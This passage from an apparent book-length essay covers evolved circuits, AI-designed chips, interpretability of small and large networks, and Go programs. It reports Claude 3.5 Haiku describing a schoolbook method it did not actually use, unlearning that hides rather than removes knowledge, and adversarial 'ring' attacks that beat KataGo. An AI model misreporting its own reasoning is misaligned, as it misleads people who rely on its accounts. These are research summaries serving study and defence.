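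Even the real oscillators depended on unexpected details. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 per cent. Some circuits stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again when reloaded, whether the iron was on or off, but failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to ground.

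### An antenna that people could check

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission shows that a search can produce a strange design without these problems. Its three satellites, each about half a metre across, needed small antennas to communicate with the ground. Linden, Hornby and colleagues used evolutionary search to design one. The result was a single wire with irregular bends.

The engineers decided in advance that the antenna would be a bent wire, weigh less than 165 grams, and fit into a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. The program evolved short lists of building instructions, such as extending the wire by a certain length or turning by a certain angle. A simulator calculated how each antenna would send and receive. The score combined how well the antenna matched the satellite's electronics, how strong its signal was at each angle, and how even the signal was all the way around,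 which mattered because the satellite would spin about 40 times a minute.

The team also set a stricter target than the mission needed. At the most important angles, the signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions. The score penalised anything less than 2 decibels above that level (about 58 per cent more power), so a slightly imperfect copy would probably still meet the requirement. The team ruled out branching wires because they had found these hard to build precisely enough. According to NASA, the software designed the antenna as if it were already bolted to the spacecraft, since nearby metal affects how an antenna performs.

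While an earlier evolved antenna was going through flight tests, mission planners changed the satellites' orbit. The new orbit required some signal straight along the antenna's axis, where the earlier design, with four identical arms, had none. The team switched to a single arm, changed how designs were scored, and had a new prototype in less than a month.

NASA tested the new antenna in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves. The team also measured antennas in pairs on a model of the spacecraft, because each satellite carried two. A pair of conventional, contractor-designed antennas reached 38 per cent efficiency. A pair with one of each type reached 80 per cent, and two evolved antennas reached 93 per cent. The mission launched with the evolved antenna in March 2006.

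Probably nobody can give a separate reason for each bend in the wire, but any antenna engineer can calculate what the whole wire does from Maxwell's equations, the laws of electric and magnetic fields. The search could use only the effects in the simulator, so it could not come to depend on a computer across the room. The main remaining risk was that the simulator might be wrong, and the chamber tests checked for that. But a simulated search cannot find effects that the simulator leaves out, such as the timing in Thompson's circuit.

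### Wireless chips that look like QR codes

Headlines about chips that people cannot understand became common after December 2024, when researchers at Princeton University and IIT Madras published a study in *Nature Communications* on using deep learning to design wireless chips. Besides transistors, such chips contain small metal shapes that guide, split and filter high-frequency signals. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, an earlier paper by the Princeton group, explains that designers usually start from a known arrangement and adjust its dimensions. The group's leader, Kaushik Sengupta, argued in a talk for the IEEE Solid-State Circuits Society that there is no reason to think this produces the best possible design.

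The group's alternative is inverse design, in which engineers state how a component should behave and a program looks for a metal pattern that behaves that way. Simulating every candidate pattern accurately would take too long. *AI Designs Computer Chips We Can’t Understand* (Andrei, 2025) reports that the researchers trained neural networks to predict a pattern's electromagnetic behaviour from its shape. The program could then design a filter in minutes instead of days or weeks. The team also made antennas that work in two frequency bands and power dividers, which split a signal between several outputs.

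*IMS Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* (2024), a related paper from the group, uses deep learning to design power amplifiers for very high-frequency (millimetre-wave) signals. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* summarises an article in which Sengupta reported that prototypes had beaten the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

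Sengupta told The Engineer that "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." The physics of these metal patterns is no more mysterious than that of the NASA antenna, and engineers can simulate both. But they can't explain the patterns as they usually explain a circuit, by describing what each piece does as the signal passes from one to the next. A pattern's behavior depends on its whole shape, so an engineer can calculate what it does but can't say what a particular patch of metal is for. The chips are still much less obscure than Thompson's circuit, whose timing nobody could reproduce in a simulation.

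Andrei warns that engineers may find it hard to predict how a chip whose design they cannot follow will behave in all conditions, or to trace a fault in it. Sengupta also said that there are "pitfalls that still require human designers to correct." One likely source of error is the network that predicts how well each pattern will perform. A program that ranks patterns by these predictions will select some good patterns and some that the network overrates, much as the Doom player benefited from errors in its imitation game. Engineers can catch these mistakes by fully simulating the finalists and then measuring a finished chip.

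In August 2025, Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a grant of nearly $10 million for a project led by Sengupta to automate more of the design process. Other groups have also taken up the idea. Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026), in *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner*, combined a predictive neural network with a genetic algorithm to design the metal pattern that joins the two halves of a Doherty amplifier, which saves power when running below full strength. They built two amplifiers to test the method.

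A team at the University of Southern California did not use a predicting network. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes how Vinay Chenna, a PhD student, and Hossein Hashemi, a professor, divide a chip into tiny pixels on up to seven layers of metal. Their program starts from a simple shape such as a spiral, adds or removes metal at random, and runs a full simulation after each change. It keeps the change if the circuit improves and otherwise reverses it. One component can have up to 10 to the power of 324 possible layouts, equivalent to about 1,076 on-or-off pixels. Chenna estimated that generating enough examples to train a network would take several decades.

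The program may propose only layouts that existing factories can make, and a commercial manufacturer has produced the chips. One set of power amplifiers turned more than 30 per cent of the power they drew into radio signal, at the high frequencies that car radar uses. Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, could not explain why the program's designs were better than his own. In another chip, which amplifies weak incoming signals, each stage looks wrong by textbook standards, but the stages work well together. The program scored the amplifier as a whole, so its designs did not need each stage to be good by itself. Dividing a circuit into parts that make sense separately helps people design it, but it can rule out some of the best circuits.

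### Making robustness part of the test

In all these cases the search could use any physical effect available during the test, and a design that relied on conditions in the laboratory could score as well as one that would work anywhere. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about AI more broadly, that one optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. People who want a robust device therefore have to make robustness part of the test.

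Thompson planned to do this with about ten chips from separate batches, each at a different temperature and with varying supply voltages. A circuit would score highly only if it worked on all of them. The search would take no longer, because the chips could run at the same time. Whitley and colleagues report that Thompson later built such a set-up, which he called the Evolvatron. Designers who use simulators can vary the conditions in software instead. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* describes inverse-designed microwave components that keep performing well despite small manufacturing variations.

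Even if a finished circuit works on ten new chips chosen at random, up to 26 per cent of all such chips could still fail, at 95 per cent confidence. This limit comes from the same calculation that gives the 3/n rule. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 new chips, all of which must work. The ten chips from the search don't count towards the total, because the program selected the circuit for working on them.

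Testing circuits on more chips and at more temperatures also does not help with a requirement that the score leaves out. Whitley and colleagues evolved a circuit that was supposed to pulse at a set frequency, and they scored it by counting its pulses for one second. The score did not measure how regular the pulses were. The winning circuit had the right count, but its pulses came at irregular intervals, and in later measurements its frequency was off by as much as 100 Hz.

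A stricter test also has a drawback. Bird and Layzell point out that constraining the search makes circuits easier to understand but gives up the advantages of unconventional designs, including new sensors. Sometimes engineers can instead let a circuit depend on its particular chip and adapt it to each one. When Thompson moved the tone circuit to a new corner of the chip, another 100 generations restored perfect performance. At 50 circuits per generation and five seconds per circuit, that takes about seven hours. A laboratory could accept this for a single instrument kept at a steady temperature, but a phone manufacturer could not repeat it for millions of phones.

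## How a small neural network invented its own way to add

Researchers never found out how Thompson's tone circuit measured time, but they had more success with a small neural network that learned to add. It learned modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock. Four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used 113 instead of 12, so the numbers ran from 0 to 112, and 100 plus 20 gave 7.

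The network was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the design behind today's language models. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

The network soon memorised every training pair but still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. By then the network must have contained some general method for adding, and Nanda and colleagues set out to find it in the weights.

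### Numbers as angles

They found that the network turns each number into a position on a circle. If there are p numbers, the number n sits at an angle of 2πkn/p, where the frequency k is the number of times the full list of numbers winds around the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. Going past a full turn has the same effect as subtracting p, so adding angles automatically follows the "start again" rule.

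The network gives every possible answer c a score, and the highest score wins:

score(c) = sum over a few frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine equals 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and is smaller otherwise. The right answer makes every term equal to 1.

For example, if p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9, and 9 − 7 = 2, so the answer should be 2. With k = 1, the angle for c = 2 is 2π × 7/7, a full turn, and its cosine is 1. For c = 3, the angle is six sevenths of a turn, or about 309 degrees, and its cosine is 0.62. The other scores are calculated the same way.

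| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to identify the right answer here, but the margin over the nearest wrong answers is only 0.38. With all three, it is 3.5. The extra frequencies matter much more when p is 113, because neighbouring positions on the circle are only about 3 degrees apart, so a single frequency would separate the right answer from the closest wrong one by about 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer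 about 2.6.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle rather than the angle itself. It combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Nobody had put these identities into the network or suggested that it use a circle.

### Removing the frequencies

A pattern in the weights could be a coincidence, so the researchers tested it by changing the network. Its predictions got much worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, but improved when they removed everything except the five, which cut the network's average error (its "loss") by 70 per cent. The rest of the output was mostly noise left over from training.

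Of the network's 512 neurons, the small units that each output a single number, 433 closely followed a simple formula made of sines and cosines of one frequency. The researchers also replaced those neurons with the formulas, which raised the loss by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. The formula for the final scores accounted for 95 per cent of their variation.

Once the team knew the five frequencies, they could measure how well the network did at each stage of training with only those frequencies, and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised answers. Over the next 8,000 the circular method took shape, while the test score hardly moved. The score jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, which steadily pushes weights towards zero during training, removed the memorised answers. A tester who watched only the score would have seen a sudden new ability,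 although the method behind it had been developing for most of the run. Nanda and colleagues still had no general way to predict when such a jump would come.

The result matters because it showed that people can sometimes recover a complete method from trained weights. Nobody needs the explanation to trust the network's sums, because a computer can try all 12,769 pairs in a moment.

### A different method for the same sums

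Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a slightly different network may add in another way. They trained two small transformers on addition with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism that controls how much each input influences the result, and it learned the method above, which they call the Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention at a constant value, which removed an easy way to multiply two inputs. That network also put the numbers on circles, but then processed them differently.

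The network averaged the two positions, which gives a point inside the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and so do 12 and 4. The midpoints of both pairs lie on the line that runs from 2 through the centre to 8. Each sum has its own line, and the lines divide the face into slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza.

Unlike the Clock, the Pizza has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the face. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, where all the lines cross, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the two sums are different. The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by the size of cos(πk(a − b)/p). With p = 7 and k = 1, this factor is 0.90 for 5 and 4, but only 0.22 for 5 and 2, which are nearly opposite. The network makes up for this by using several circles, because a pair that is opposite on one is usually not opposite on another.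 With one circle left in place, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three, it got 91.4 per cent right, while the Clock network got them all right.

Zhong and colleagues tested both formulas on the second network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. Someone who assumed from the earlier paper that this network was also a Clock would have had an explanation that looked mostly right, but they could not have used it to predict which sums were most likely to go wrong, because the Clock formula leaves out the distance between a and b.

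Modest changes to a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other. Some networks arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves instead of circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract method that would cover all these variants. A tester would still have to know which variant a network had learned, because its weak spots depend on the variant.

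### What Claude does with 36 + 59

Large language models learn to add as a by-product of learning to predict text. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, arrives at its answers. The researchers broke the model's activity into features and traced how some features switched on others.

For 36 + 59, the model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other worked out its last digit. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the full paper, highlights a feature that activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5. The reviewer compares this to a memorised multiplication table. If the rough route puts the answer between 88 and 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

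When someone asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, written down the 5 and carried the 1, which is the method children learn at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of getting the answers. The mismatch can be explained without any intent to deceive, since the training rewarded both skills and didn't require them to match.

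Anyone can still follow the steps in the schoolbook account to confirm that 36 + 59 is 95. But readers can't use it to predict how well the model will do on the next sum, because the model did not use those steps.

Anthropic's explanation has better support than the model's own, since the researchers could intervene on the features they had identified. In another part of the study, they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three. Replacing the "opposite" features with those for "synonym", or the "small" features with those for "hot", changed the answers accordingly. According to the review, the synonym swap took about four times the usual activation in each language, and such a strong intervention leaves some doubt about how closely the altered model resembles the normal one.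 The work was also slow, with people taking a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words, according to Anthropic.

### How readable single neurons are

Anthropic studied features because many researchers had given up on interpreting neurons directly. In InceptionV1, a well-known image-recognition network, one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers then trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied its features instead of the original neurons.

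In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that this detour had been largely unnecessary. Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the new explanation that the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share.

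Cammarata's main figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

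Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A reader who knows this history sees one job that spread, but might have counted two from the finished neuron alone.

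Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model, then checked whether the descriptions could be used to predict when the neurons would fire. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Vague or flattering descriptions would probably have failed these tests.

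A 95 per cent success rate can still mislead anyone using such a description as an alarm. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time whether or not the neuron fired, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for each real one.

Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name John both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributes the same word each time, though it would seem to mix computing with scripture if judged only by the texts that activate it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.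 This figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90 per cent, because a neuron that contributed unrelated concepts at different times would pass Shone and Dunlap's test but fail Cammarata's.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already shown in January that neurons describe a model's computation about as compactly as the features from sparse autoencoders. Older evidence points the other way, at least for images. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, combinations of neurons gave more complete and easily understood explanations than single neurons did. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how both sides could be partly right. Linsefors expects this kind of compression in the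 residual stream, the shared running total that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons.

The most useful objection so far is about quantity. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the parts of their model they tested, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the exercise on 23 open models, holding the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but they have so many more that the number in use still rose, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Someone could know what each of those neurons does and still be unable to predict what they will do together. The same group has not yet tested the 90 per cent figure but plans to.

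Others think Cammarata has claimed too much too early. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures are compatible if Hilton meant whole computations and Cammarata meant individual parts. The modular addition result explained how all the parts of a network produce the answer, and nobody has such an explanation for a large language model.

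### Distinctions that people have no word for

Perhaps more work would explain the remaining 2 to 4 per cent of poles. But in *Xeno-Interpretability* (September 2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations, a term that excludes new ideas people could understand once they were explained. Researchers might be able to find, measure and change a xeno-representation without being able to say what it means.

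Pierucci and colleagues support the idea with a counting argument. Three neurons that can each be on or off have 8 possible states, and there are 256 ways to sort 8 states into two groups. Ten such neurons have 1,024 states and about 10 to the power of 308 ways to sort them. For an idealised network with infinitely many states, the number of possible groupings is a larger infinity than the number of finite descriptions, so most groupings have no description in any language. The mathematics is correct but, as they recognise, gives the conclusion little support. Nearly all of these groupings are arbitrary, and the argument can't show that a trained model uses even one grouping that lacks a description.

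Their better argument is that the way researchers search favors familiar concepts. Someone who wants to find "deception" in a model starts with labelled examples of deception, and so finds either deception or nothing. Even methods that start without labels are judged successful when people can name what they find. The work on neurons has this bias too, because a neuron passes when an agent can describe it in ordinary language. It isn't surprising that interpretability has mostly found familiar concepts.

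Pierucci and colleagues set three conditions for a candidate. Researchers must be able to find the same internal structure across many prompts. Changing that structure must affect the model's behaviour in specific ways, and more than a random change of equal strength does, in a test that uses fresh data and a procedure fixed in advance. Attempts to describe the structure's meaning must stay weak or contradict one another while the structure itself remains stable. They stress that causal effects alone are not enough, because a structure with clear effects may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

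The requirement about failed descriptions is the hardest to satisfy, because the tools may be at fault for a failure. For example, small networks learn modular multiplication as readily as addition, but for some time their method looked unreadable because they seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that researchers had been analysing the networks with a mathematical transform suited to addition. The version suited to multiplication revealed a simple pattern, in which the networks turn multiplication into addition and then use a circle.

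The method is the one behind logarithm tables, which turn multiplication into addition. With p = 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 when divided by 7, so every number from 1 to 6 matches a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, a network can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5, which is the exponent for the number 5. This is the right answer, since 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5. A researcher who had applied only the wrong transform might have mistaken a method mathematicians understand well for something beyond human concepts.

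Convincing evidence would therefore require several independent groups to try different kinds of analysis and all fail to describe what the structure represents. As a control, someone would also have to train a model to use an odd but describable distinction and check that the same tools can find it. If the tools miss the planted distinction, their failure to identify the candidate means little. It would also help to try teaching people the candidate distinction from examples, as researchers have done with concepts extracted from a chess program. If people learned to sort new examples as the model does, they would have acquired the concept, even if they had no word for it. If anyone found a short formula that predicted the structure's activity on new inputs, the case for calling it alien would be much weaker.

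No candidate is known to have passed tests like these. The proposal still matters for safety because people who monitor models look for things they can name, such as deception or power seeking. An engineer could monitor an unnamed structure by its location and raise an alarm when it became active, but would have trouble predicting which new situations would activate it without knowing what it tracks.

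### Relying on a routine after explaining it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that opacity keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses because nobody can fully set limits on a model's behaviour, and a small number of mistakes could do great harm. He hopes interpretability will make it possible to bound the errors. This is a demanding standard because a bound has to cover everything the system might do, so the parts that an explanation leaves out matter as much as the parts it includes.

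At present the explanations leave out a lot. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 2 to 4 per cent are unexplained, 40,000 to 80,000 poles are unaccounted for. They could all be harmless, but the audit can't show that. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises another coverage problem, which is that how readable a model looks depends on the text researchers use to study it. This matters because part of the original reason for studying the insides of models was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tried. Explanations are therefore subject to distribution shift too.

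The most obvious obstacle used to be the amount of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of it for a network with one layer and a single task. Agents that write and test descriptions of neurons have greatly reduced this work. But these agents are learned systems too, so their explanations need their own evaluator. Labels that sound right are not enough, because sparse autoencoders can find sensible-looking features even in networks that have random weights and have learned nothing.

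A partial explanation can do harm if people act as though it were complete. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then confirm that it no longer answers questions on the subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models treated this way and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge without removing it. The behavioural test had given a false sense of security. But the same study found that neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which offer no explanation. A developer who needs a filter today should probably choose the classifier.

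Explanations are already useful for deciding what to test. A tester who knows the Pizza formula can check pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other, which a random sample might include too rarely to reveal a problem. Claude's two routes for addition also suggest a test. If the route for the last digit is reliable and the rough estimate is sometimes wrong, wrong answers should tend to be off by exactly ten, such as 85 or 105 for 36 + 59. A tester could look for that pattern in a few thousand sums, and finding it would support Anthropic's account and show where the model is weak. Sums can be checked with a calculator, but most of the work people give to large models has no comparable check.

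## Go strategies that no player had taught

The board game Go always ends with a winner, so a program can play millions of games and score each one accurately without human help, even though no calculator can confirm that a given move is good. Go therefore became an early test of how far a system could get with methods of its own.

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

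In self-play, a program learns from games against itself. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes how the AI company DeepMind trained a Go program this way, starting from random moves. As in AlphaDev, a neural network rates the possible next moves and forecasts the result, and a search explores the most promising moves. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that its first guesses get closer to the search's choices and its forecasts get closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

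After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it was also stronger than a later version that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top player.

### Move 37 and the corner openings

DeepMind first trained the version of AlphaGo that played Lee in Seoul in 2016 on thousands of games by amateurs and professionals, then had it play against itself. Even so, its 37th move in the second game was one that players had taught each other to avoid, a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone) on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line, because further in they usually give the opponent too much territory along the side.

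Dharna and colleagues reprint an interview in which David Silver, who was there with DeepMind's team, recalls that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who watched from the company's London office, told Dharna's group that people there spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

AlphaGo might have won without the move, so the win is weak evidence that the move was good. The later judgement of Go players is stronger evidence, and Silver says they now consider the move reasonable.

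AlphaGo Zero had no human games to imitate, so its training shows more clearly what self-play can find. According to Silver, it rediscovered the joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them for sequences that people didn't know, which top players now study.

AlphaGo Zero also learned things in an odd order. According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), it rapidly picked up openings, tactics and endgames but understood ladders only much later. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group, sometimes right across the board. Beginners learn about ladders early, but a program could evidently become strong without understanding them.

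### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that Go fit a pattern seen throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who rely on search and learning and use far more computing power. This happens because computing gets cheaper much faster than researchers' knowledge grows.

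In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go programs followed the same pattern 20 years later. Sutton also finds it in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision. He thinks the world is too complex for people to write down what a mind should contain. In his view, they should build in only the methods for finding things out, to produce AI agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have ...".

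The 100–0 result seems to support this, but it can't by itself establish whether human knowledge holds a program back, because AlphaGo Zero also used one network where the older program had two, and it judged positions differently. Silver and Hassabis credit the new learning method with most of the improvement, but their comparison can't show how much of that came from leaving out the human games.

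Later work on Go also gives some support to human-directed design. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes KataGo, an openly available program that learns by self-play but includes several improvements designed by people. One marks the stones that a ladder could capture, which AlphaGo Zero had to learn to spot for itself. Together they made KataGo's training several orders of magnitude more efficient than that of earlier programs such as ELF OpenGo. Sutton could fairly answer that human knowledge always helps in the short term, but someone with a fixed budget may care more about the short term.

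Go also suits Sutton's argument unusually well, because a program can play millions of practice games and the rules always determine who won. A search for good medical treatments has neither advantage.

### What players learned from the programs

People have been able to learn at least some of what programs have discovered in Go and chess. If a program's discoveries were beyond human understanding, people would have to take them on trust.

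In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They found that players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Novel moves, meaning those not in earlier records, became more common and became associated with better decisions.

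Shin and colleagues say only that the programs may have prompted players to leave traditional strategies and explore. This caution is sensible because the study compares two periods, and professional Go could have changed in other ways between them. The measure also depends on the program that evaluated the moves, so a player who copied a mistake common to Go programs could get a good score for it.

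Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested learning more directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing itself. They searched its network's internal activity for concepts and kept those that were uncommon in human games and that another network could learn from example positions. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in them. All four did better when they then tried new positions of the same kind.

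The result is encouraging for anyone who worries that people won't be able to learn what machines know. But with only four grandmasters, the study can't cleanly separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice. The researchers had also selected concepts that could be taught, so the grandmasters' success doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's other knowledge people could learn.

### Beating KataGo with a ring

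Wang and colleagues set out to beat KataGo without playing Go well. They trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, so only the attacker learned, unlike in self-play. The attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. The team blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker then lost every game.

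They trained another attacker against the protected version, and it found a more serious weakness. This attacker places a group of stones and gets KataGo to surround them, so that KataGo's stones join up in a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo often has time to save the ring, for example by capturing some of the stones around it, but it doesn't respond to the danger. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

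The attacker won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won most games. Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before it moves. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97 per cent of games against the unprotected version. At 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72 per cent.

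KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and ordinary amateurs easily beat the attacker, so these players can't be ranked in a single order of skill.

People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program on a public Go server. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine free stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would be almost certain to beat anyone.

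*Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, lists five other programs with KataGo's weakness, including FineArt from the Chinese company Tencent. This is an example of Butler and Finelli's warning that separately written programs may share mistakes. A player who checked one of these programs against the others could have got the same wrong answer from all of them.

### Three attempted repairs

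From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started a small share of its training games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions where the encircling attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that new attackers could still beat the improved networks, mostly with rings of slightly different shapes. One found an entirely different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit.

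Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The final KataGo could beat the attackers from earlier rounds but not the last one. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for that version of KataGo, won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

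The remaining idea was to change the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly, but it had the same weakness.

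The table shows how often attackers using rings won at high levels of search.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before the repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, before the repairs | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
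| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
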